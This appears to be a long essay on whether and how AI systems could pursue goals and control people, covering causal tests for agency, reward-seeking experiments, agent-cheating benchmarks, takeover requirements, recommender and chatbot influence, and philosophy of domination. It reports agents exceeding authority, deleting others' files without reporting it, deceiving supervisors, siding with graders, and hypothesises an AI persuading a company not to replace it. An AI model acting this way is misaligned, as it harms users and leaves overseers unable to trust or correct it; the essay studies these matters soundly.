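A rock that happens to fit a pipe can stop the water as well as a valve can, so a result doesn't show that anything was aiming for it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed testing for an agent by asking whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay as it was and let water past. But a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive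 to price.

Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can head left or right. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, so a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. It will also change direction if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four.

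Another experiment can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that cares about its position only as a way to get cheese no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, experiments like these identify every decision in a system and the goal it serves. One assumption is that agents always choose the best option, which real agents often don't.

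A rock falling down a hillside does not pass the test. It takes a different path if someone reshapes the slope, but it would respond to the slope in the same way even if its path had no further effects. The mouse stops responding when its choice makes no difference to what it gets.

A thermostat fails this test for agency because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, it would keep switching the heater on as the room got colder. The thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. A system can therefore control something without being an agent in this sense, as long as its actions keep having the effects its designers expected.

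An AI system trained by reinforcement learning learns from rewards by trial and error. Once training ends, it usually keeps behaving the same way even if its actions start to have different effects. Training under the new conditions would have produced a different system, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, and argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

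Whether a recommender system can be a controller depends on how engineers built it. A video site might choose videos by predicting which ones each user will click on. If the predictions come from past clicks, they reflect how earlier recommendations changed people's opinions. If those opinions had reacted differently, the system would have learned to recommend different videos, so Kenton and colleagues think it can count as influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. A system whose predictions depend only on what users thought beforehand doesn't count, even though it might recommend the same videos today.

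Kenton and colleagues don't discuss markets, but their test can give different answers about one depending on which variables the investigator includes. If bakers become less willing to cut back when flour gets expensive, the price has to rise further to end a shortage, and in a free market it does. An investigator who looks only at prices and shortages might conclude that the market is an agent trying to prevent shortages, but one who also looks at the traders will find that they do all the adjusting, each for their own profit. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method can even give different answers for two versions of essentially the same model.

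The test is therefore more useful for asking whether a system aims at a particular result than whether it is an agent in general. The flour market adjusts to shortages, but it would not change if the mills' waste stopped harming the river, so that harm is a side effect.

A language-model agent is also usually fixed after training, but people can tell it that something has changed. If a coding agent learns that its usual command for saving files now deletes them, it can switch to another command mid-task. It can therefore pass the test without its training process, at least for changes it understands.

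In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that resembles this test, though they designed it to find out whether models act on what they believe their grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores a model's answers. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader rewarded a certain style of code while OpenAI's leaders wanted a different one, and the other copy read the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it thinks the grader prefers, its belief about the grader is affecting what it does.

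In tests of OpenAI's o3, versions from later stages of reinforcement learning sided with the grader more than earlier versions did. In another experiment, whether a late version broke a promise to its supervisor depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. These versions had no safety training, so the results may not apply to the models people use, but they are good evidence that training can produce a goal that nobody intended.

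### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behavior by assuming that it does, and that there is nothing more to having them. For example, we can predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, from its program, or by assuming that it wants to win and can see good moves. The last method is by far the easiest. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, however, doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict.

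Dennett was willing to credit even a thermostat with very simple beliefs and goals, because describing it that way works under normal conditions. The causal test is stricter because it depends on what happens when conditions change. That makes it more relevant to a possible AI takeover, in which people would be trying to make the AI's actions fail.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse running towards cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If a black hole were going to swallow the mouse whichever way it went, aimless wandering would look the same as a search for the black hole.

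Behaviour often doesn't show exactly what the goal is, but experimenters can narrow it down, for example by replacing the cheese with bread. People's goals are often vague too. Someone who can't tell whether an AI wants money or what money buys may still be able to show that it works around attempts to take its money away.

Researchers have also tried to measure how fully a system pursues a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieved with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

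goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using measurements that were slightly wrong each time. Suppose choosing blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower, and the model measures well enough to build an 18 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one. It gains 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choice, so its score is 2/3. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has. Most of the models tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task.

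Behaviour alone can't show whether a model failed because it wasn't trying or because it misunderstood its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore also examined the internal activity of a small model as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. From this activity they could reconstruct a rough map of the grid and some of the moves the model was planning. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time. The model pursued its given goal, but it also seems to have had a habit of collecting keys.

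### Whether control requires consciousness or chosen goals

The philosopher John Searle thought that behaviour could never show that a computer had goals. In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he argued that computers have no motivation or agency, so there is no real danger of them rising up against people. On this view, a chess computer manipulates symbols that people interpret as a game, and it has no desire to win.

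But a chess computer that wants nothing in Searle's sense still counters each of its opponent's attempts to escape checkmate. Companies also set and pursue goals, though few people think companies have experiences of their own. Chin and colleagues accordingly allow any "biological, cyber-physical or social actor" to be in control if it can set goals. Searle could answer that a company's goals depend on the conscious people who run it, which may be true but doesn't show that an unconscious system would be easier to stop. Consciousness matters more to whether an AI could deserve blame or be harmed.

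A stronger objection is that AI systems don't choose their own goals. If all of an AI agent's goals came from its owner, the owner might be the one in control, just as a household is when it sets a thermostat.

However, an agent that is given a goal can still set lower-level goals, as an employee does. A shop owner who tells an agent to increase sales may let it decide whether to cut prices or flatter the customers, and to try something else if that fails. People don't choose their most basic desires either, as Dennett conceded. Who can change the goal matters more than who chose it. The owner is still in control if they can replace the goal whenever they like, but not if training has given the agent a goal they don't know about, or if the agent can prevent them from changing it.

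### What AI agents pursue now

AI agents sometimes act against their users' intentions. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published tests of how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent.

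Even a low rate can matter because agents often get chances to cheat in ordinary work, Gray Swan points out in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At 0.8 per cent, an agent with 20 such chances a day would cheat about once every six days. The rates also depend on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs but had an 11 per cent chance of cheating on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next-lowest rate on CheatBench was 39 per cent.

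Most of this cheating is a forbidden way of doing what the user asked. The agent that deleted the file, for example, was freeing up space as asked. Some cases look more like the pursuit of a different goal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code and coached whistleblowers while working as agents.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports on incidents collected from METR's own tests and other sources. In 25 of them, an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived people, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked more closely. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs. METR also judged that the agents were far from able to keep an unauthorised copy running against a serious effort to shut it down.

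This is good evidence that AI agents can have goals their users didn't choose, but most of these goals concern a single task and end with it. Wanting a high score on a coding test is very different from wanting humanity to be in a particular state. An AI with a goal for humanity might hide it, and the experiments on graders suggest that a model's good behaviour in tests can depend on what it thinks the tests reward. This makes such a goal harder to rule out, but it isn't evidence that any current system has one.

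### What controlling humanity would require

To control humanity, an AI would need a goal for people, information about what they were doing, and enough different responses to overcome their resistance. Its goal would determine how much information and how many responses it needed. An AI whose only goal was to stop anyone from building a rival might watch the few factories that make advanced chips and leave most people alone. An AI whose goal was for everyone to hold certain opinions would have to monitor and influence billions of people.

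Information alone isn't enough to control people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly one officer or informer for every 60 people. The government still couldn't stop its citizens from leaving through Hungary, and it held back from using force when about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig that October. AI surveillance and automated forces might overcome these limits, but as long as an AI needed people to run its power stations and repair its computers, those people could bargain with it or shut it down.

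Control of humanity would also have to last, and current models become less consistent over long tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave several models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance (error that changes from one attempt to the next) rather than bias (consistent error). They infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

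That inference is weaker than it sounds, because the share of error that comes from variance doesn't show how large the errors are. If an expert archer's few misses scatter evenly around the bullseye, all of the error is variance, even though the archer is clearly aiming at it. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the opposite point, that a rock would count as perfectly coherent even though it aims at nothing. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts made models more consistent. An AI trying to control humanity could combine attempts too, and could correct many of its mistakes along the way. The results from Hägele and colleagues still suggest that AI could cause a lot of harm without aiming to.

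### Many competing AI systems

One dominant AI could in principle meet these requirements, but many competing AIs might not. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will evolve by natural selection. This requires only that things vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some versions spread more than others. AI developers already produce many versions and build on the ones that succeed. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AIs that gain influence and promote their own spread, even when this harms people.

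Suppose 1 per cent of the AI assistants in use act without asking for permission, and that this makes them more useful to businesses. If their number grows by 20 per cent a month relative to the more cautious ones, they will make up half of all assistants in a little over two years, even if no person or AI wanted this to happen.

Competing AIs would then be in the same position as the fish farmers. Each might control a company or a weapons system, but AIs could displace people through competition without being in control themselves. By the causal test, the displacement would be a side effect, because the AIs would compete in the same way even if competing stopped harming people.

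People do much of the selecting, so if customers avoid AIs that cheat, competition will favour honest ones. According to Faisal, the seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies also make some of the most capable models, so an AI doesn't currently have to cheat to succeed. But customers can only select for what they can observe, and they may not be able to tell an honest model from one that is honest only when it expects a grader to reward honesty. People would also do less of the selecting if businesses let AI systems choose which other AI systems to use.

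Many competing AIs may also be hard to distinguish from one dominant system. Thousands of copies of one model might cooperate because they share a goal. The method in *Discovering Agents* wrongly treats two agents with the same goal as one, which Kenton and colleagues hope to fix, but the difference might hardly matter to people trying to resist those copies. AIs with different goals might also reach agreements that people can't, for example by inspecting each other's code to check that neither will cheat. If they could enforce such agreements, they might escape the competition trap and become a group agent that could set goals for humanity.

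## How much AI systems steer people now

Software that ranks search results, fills social media feeds and answers questions already influences what much of humanity reads and thinks. Researchers have measured some of this influence in experiments. Influence counts as control only when it serves a goal, so we also need to ask who set the goal in each case.

If a political campaign tells a chatbot to argue for a tax cut, people are using AI to steer other people. If a video site programs its software to maximise viewing time, the company has chosen the goal, but the software may pursue it in ways nobody there thought of. An AI would be taking control for itself only if it steered people towards a goal that neither its owner nor its users had given it.

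### Performative power

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a video site's forecast of what someone will enjoy can change what they watch, because the site puts that video at the top of the page. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed measuring a company's power by how much it could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. They define performative power as

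P = max over f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z(u, f))]

Here n is the number of people, z(u) is what person u does now, and z(u, f) is what that person would do if the company switched to algorithm f. The function dist gives the size of the change, E averages over chance, and Σ adds up the results for everyone. The formula gives the largest average change per person that the company could cause by switching algorithms.

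Suppose a video site has four viewers and could either promote crime documentaries or make them hard to find. The table shows how many hours of crime documentaries each viewer would watch in a week.

| | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 | Viewer 4 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | |
| If the site promotes them | 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| If the site buries them | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

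The site's performative power is 2 hours a week even if it never buries anything, because the formula, like Dennett's definition of control, concerns what a company can do.

However, the formula doesn't measure whether the company wanted the change. A site that shuffled its recommendations at random might disrupt everyone's viewing without being able to produce any pattern it wanted. Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator can measure performative power without knowing what the company is trying to achieve. This helps competition regulators, but determining whether the company has control requires finding out its goal separately.

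The same paper distinguishes learning about people from steering them. A company that wants its predictions to be more accurate can study its users more closely, or it can make them easier to predict. Let R(a, b) be the average error of algorithm b when people behave as they do under algorithm a. After the company replaces its old algorithm, its error is

R(new, new) = R(old, new) + [R(new, new) − R(old, new)]

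The first term on the right is the error the new algorithm would make if people behaved as before. The part in brackets is the change in error caused by people responding to the new algorithm. A music service could reduce this part by playing people the same few artists until they stopped looking for others.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power can gain little by steering its users. In their simple model, a monopoly that tailors its decisions to each user has the most performative power. Two companies with interchangeable services can have none, because users who dislike one can leave for the other. Competition can therefore protect users from being steered, though it may also force companies to do things they would rather not do.

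### Search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this kind of power in online search. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that could rearrange a page of Google or Bing results before it appeared. For each new search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

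When the extension left Google's order alone, people clicked on the top result 43 per cent of the time. When it moved that result down to second place, they clicked on it 24 per cent of the time, a loss of 44 per cent of its clicks. In third place, it lost more than half. For searches that normally bring up a shopping box, the top result lost 66 per cent of its clicks if it dropped one place and the page also showed the box and advertisements.

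Relevance still affected clicks, since Google's first choice got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there. But on average, whichever result came first got the most clicks. Users in an early trial gave no sign of noticing the changes, and people can't correct for changes they haven't noticed. The participants were contacts of the researchers, so they may not be typical, though the European Commission had found a similar loss of clicks in Britain for results that dropped two places.

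The extension chose arrangements at random, so nobody was steering the participants towards anything. But in the legal case that prompted the study, Google was using its algorithm to direct shoppers to its own price-comparison service. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for pushing rival services down the page and displaying Google's own in a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google had much less influence over what people were shopping for, because someone who searches for walking boots will probably still buy walking boots.

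### Social media feeds

Opinions are harder to change than clicks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from the summer of 2023. The researchers paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use one of its two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

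The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who had to switch feeds and people who stayed on their existing feed.

| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Give priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
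| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of those of switching it off were. On an index of all the political questions, switching it on made people 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, which would move someone in the middle of the sample past roughly 5 per cent of the other participants. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported, how much they disliked the other side or how satisfied they were with their lives.

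Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's effects lasted because it introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then chose to follow. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still sees those activists' posts. This may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes. But the main findings rest on about 1,200 people, the 24 per cent of participants who had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and people who choose that feed may react differently from those who don't.

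The experiment can't show whether anyone at X wanted to make users more conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, as one would expect from software that selects for engagement. The algorithmic feed also showed conservative posts somewhat more often, and posts from news organisations less than half as often. Elon Musk owned the company by the time of the experiment, but a study of Twitter's first feed algorithm, introduced in 2016, had found that it favoured right-wing posts too. The shift in opinions may therefore have been a side effect of a commercial goal. By the causal test for agency, X was steering users' opinions only if it would have changed the feed if the feed had stopped shifting those opinions.

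*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five ways of re-ranking feeds on 9,386 social media users in 2024, four of them designed to reduce political polarisation. Re-ranking reduced polarisation and also significantly affected positive experiences and time spent actively using the platforms. It had no significant effect on the other seven of the ten main outcomes, including support for partisan violence, empathy between groups and political knowledge. The researchers chose the goal and used algorithms to pursue it, so the result shows how a platform's owner could pursue a political aim, good or bad, in the same way.

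### Persuasive chatbots

Unlike a poster, a chatbot can answer the objection someone has just raised, which seems to make it more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported experiments in which a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message GPT-4o had written.

The experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination of methods would move people an estimated 15.9 points,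 or 26.5 points if they disagreed at first.

Some methods helped much more than others:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
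| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is surprising, since many people fear that AI will use what it knows about them to manipulate them. The models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with checkable claims, but their claims were then less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, fact-checking rated only 62 per cent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. False claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

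The amount AI writes also helps to explain why it now beats expert persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further. The gap narrowed when the debaters practised against the AI, but disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed.

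AI persuasion can also change what people do. In the same set of experiments, an AI that asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children raised donations by about 21 pence a person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the paper found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so a campaign that changes people's minds may not change what they do.

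Control also means keeping something in its new state, and the persuasion experiments give much less evidence of that. Five to ten months after the contest with the debaters, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. A persuader who wanted lasting control would probably have to keep talking to people. An assistant that someone consults every day could do that, but these experiments tested conversations with strangers who were paid to take part.

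In all of these experiments, researchers decided what the AI should argue for and let it choose the words. A campaign or a government could do the same. If rival campaigns used equally persuasive AI, their efforts might partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies supplying the AI could then favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This would give owners another form of control, even if every voter and campaign had access to the same models.

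### Everyday conversations

Most chatbot users aren't talking to a system instructed to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025 for signs that ordinary use can still leave people less able to direct their own lives. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

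They define disempowerment more narrowly than a loss of influence over society. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of harm. Severe cases included Claude confirming a user's belief that the government was plotting against them, and a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

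Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). If people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot each day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

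Some conversations contained signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.048 per cent, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of them had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

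These figures may be too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it so. They may also be too high. The researchers validated the ratings partly by checking that over 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, and a moderate case rated as severe would pass that check. Severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate could account for many of them. A transcript also can't show what the person would have believed or done without the chatbot.

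The study also examined conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Conversations that showed regrettable actions got a lower share than average. A company that relies on approval as feedback may therefore miss cases in which users don't know that anything has gone wrong. Potential for harm also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

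Approval matters because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. To test whether this encourages the harmful pattern, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited it and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then selected among the answers with a preference model, a program used in training to predict which answer people would like best. Selecting this way didn't much change how common harmful answers were. Training for approval may therefore fail to remove the problem, but this test doesn't show that such training causes it.

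It is hard to say that Claude was steering these users, because in most of the worrying cases they had asked to be told what to do or wanted someone to confirm what they already suspected. When a chatbot agrees with a suspicion and the user returns with a bigger one, each can push the other further from the truth without intending to. Like the driver with the navigation app, a user who asks for advice can stay in control as long as they can tell whether the advice will get them what they want.

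### Goals that nobody assigned

The studies show people using AI to steer other people, and some show software optimising a measure that its owner or a researcher chose. None shows an AI steering people towards a goal of its own, but they were not designed to detect this. If a chatbot has been told to argue for lower taxes, researchers can learn little about what it would argue for without instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with goals its overseers don't share might talk them out of a correct judgement, but they didn't test this.

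The agents that cheat on their tasks suggest that such a goal is possible, though their cheating usually concerned a single piece of work rather than people's beliefs. A direct test could give an AI an ordinary advisory job, such as helping a company choose its software. In half the trials, one of the options would involve replacing the AI. If the AI advised against that option only in those trials, and found new arguments whenever the company resisted, it would be using persuasion for a purpose nobody had given it.

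## Whether being controlled is worse than being driven by forces

If an AI talked a company out of replacing it, the company would be stuck with software it would have been better off without. The same thing could happen because the alternative was out of stock, or because every supplier already used the old software and the company needed to stay compatible with them. The company is equally badly off in all three cases. Some philosophers think it has an extra complaint about the AI, because an agent caused the result. Others think that market pressure can wrong people in the same way, or that it makes no difference who or what caused the result.

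### The kindly master

Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) gives the best-known argument that being controlled by an agent is worse than being driven by forces. One agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere at will in the other's important choices. It can interfere by removing an option, penalizing it, lying about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose an employer could fire staff for what they say about the government but lets them say what they like at election time. The staff speak freely only because the employer allows it. Pettit takes the idea from the Romans, who thought that having a kind master did not make a slave free.

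A storm can ruin people, but it dominates them only metaphorically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that a complaint of domination is always a complaint against other people.

Two tenants might each have a 1 per cent chance of losing their home this year, one because it is beside a river that sometimes floods, and the other because the landlord can evict tenants at will but rarely does. Pettit thinks the landlord's tenant has a further complaint, which would remain however small the risk became. That tenant has a reason to laugh at the landlord's jokes and keep quiet about a broken boiler, while the risk of flooding gives the other tenant no reason to defer to anyone. By Pettit's test, people are free from domination if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

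Critics object that this makes domination too common, because a strong person could beat up a weaker one and a carer could hurt a patient. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman therefore counts only actual or attempted interference as domination. Niko Kolodny argues that enough people could always join forces against anyone, so on Pettit's view nobody could escape domination.

Pettit answers Kolodny by distinguishing an agent that already has the power to interfere from one that merely could form. A class of students could drive their professor out of the room if they all tried, but no student can count on the others to join in. But when a homeless person walks into an expensive restaurant, each diner can expect the others and the staff to help throw him out. Laws against abuse mean that a carer can't abuse a patient with impunity, though abuse remains possible.

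If Pettit is right, AI systems could dominate people without harming them. Bales, who counts domination as one of three kinds of disempowerment, thinks AI systems would probably dominate people if they controlled armies and economies and had no need to consider human interests. He allows that they might build institutions that limited each system's power over people.

The hardest case for Pettit is a slave whose master is certain never to interfere. Anyone who thinks this slave has nothing to complain about probably objects to the risk of interference, which floods also pose, rather than to having a master. But real masters can change their minds, die or sell the slave to someone else, so in practice having a master nearly always brings that risk.

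### Domination without a dominator

Karl Marx thought that a market could compel people much as a master does. On William Clare Roberts's reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, a producer has to consider what is most profitable before deciding anything, as a slave has to consider what the master wants. A carpenter may think that solid oak chairs are the best use of her skill, but she has to make flat-pack ones if they are more profitable, just as Marx's factory owner had to buy the faster machine. She can't appeal to the market, only compete in it, which adds to the pressure on everyone else.

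Nineteenth-century American labour reformers had a related complaint. One wrote that because a privileged few owned the land and tools, a worker "cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master". Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination. If someone with no savings starts looking for work tomorrow, no employer has any power over her yet, but she can't afford to refuse all of them. She is already unfree in some way that can't be traced to any particular boss.

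Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan extend the argument to laws and customs. Gädeke imagines a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slaveholder. For a few minutes the robber has unchecked power over his victim, but it would be odd to say that he dominates the slaveholder. The law still treats the robber as property, and any white stranger could have him seized. Gädeke thinks domination depends on the standing that a society gives each of them, which keeps its effect even when nobody in particular is enforcing it.

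Pettit and his allies reply that agents dominate *through* structures. Property law gives power to the employer and custom gives it to the slaveholder, but they are the ones who can use it. This reply fits well with the warehouses that the economist Yanis Varoufakis describes, where software assigns the work and cuts the hours of people who fall behind. The staff usually can't contest its decisions, but managers installed the software and could change its targets. The reply fits less well with the job-seeker, since employers who don't act together aren't a group agent. Pettit could say that she is at risk of domination but not yet dominated, but this seems to understate her problem, because she is certain to end up with some boss.

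Much of this dispute is about how broadly to define "domination". Both sides think the job-seeker's position may be unjust, and both would give her an alternative, such as an income she could live on while she looked for a better job. The difference matters more when people choose a remedy. Replacing a cruel employer with a kind one doesn't relieve the pressure to take any available job, while changing the structure that creates this pressure might leave a particular bully in charge. Marx's carpenter also illustrates how a force can take over someone's working life as thoroughly as a master could, even if no one is dominating her in Pettit's sense.

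### What if nobody is behind it?

Philosophers who write about free will have a way of testing whether the agent matters. They describe a person under another agent's control, remove the controller step by step, and ask what has changed. The best-known version comes from Derk Pereboom's *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In each of four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, after thinking it over and without any compulsion he is aware of:

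1. Neuroscientists act on Plum's brain from moment to moment, producing the selfish reasoning that leads to the murder.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and then left him alone.
3. His family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

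Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't morally responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could affect Plum's responsibility, so Plum isn't responsible in the last case either. If he is right, determinism rules out moral responsibility.

Alfred Mele's version, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), involves only one intervention. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She lives in a deterministic world and can predict everything in it, so she assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, that will grow into a man named Ernie. Ernie becomes a sane, thoughtful adult, and thirty years later he decides after careful reflection to do exactly what Diana planned. If the same egg had formed by ordinary conception, Ernie would have lived the same life and made the same decision, so it is hard to see why he would be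 responsible in one case and not in the other. Mele doesn't take a side on whether determinism and free will are compatible.

People who think determinism and responsibility are compatible can answer in two ways, which the philosopher Michael McKenna named hard-line and soft-line replies. McKenna takes the hard line, that a manipulated person can be responsible too. He reverses Pereboom's argument by starting from the ordinary case. It isn't obvious that an ordinary person in a deterministic world lacks responsibility, and if the steps between the cases make no difference, it isn't obvious that Plum lacks it in the first case either. This is consistent, but it means blaming someone whose thoughts other people were producing at the time. Pereboom answers that someone undecided about the ordinary case should let the clearer case of manipulation help settle it.

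People who give a soft-line reply look for a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. They might say that the neuroscientists interrupt Plum's thinking so often that the decision isn't really his. But the defender of the argument can then describe a gentler manipulation, and in Mele's case of Ernie, there is almost nothing to object to except Diana herself. One could say that Diana is the difference, since she had a plan for Ernie and blind causes have none. Pereboom responds by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance and has the same effects on Plum. He thinks Plum still isn't responsible, which would mean that the manipulators' intentions weren't what excused him.

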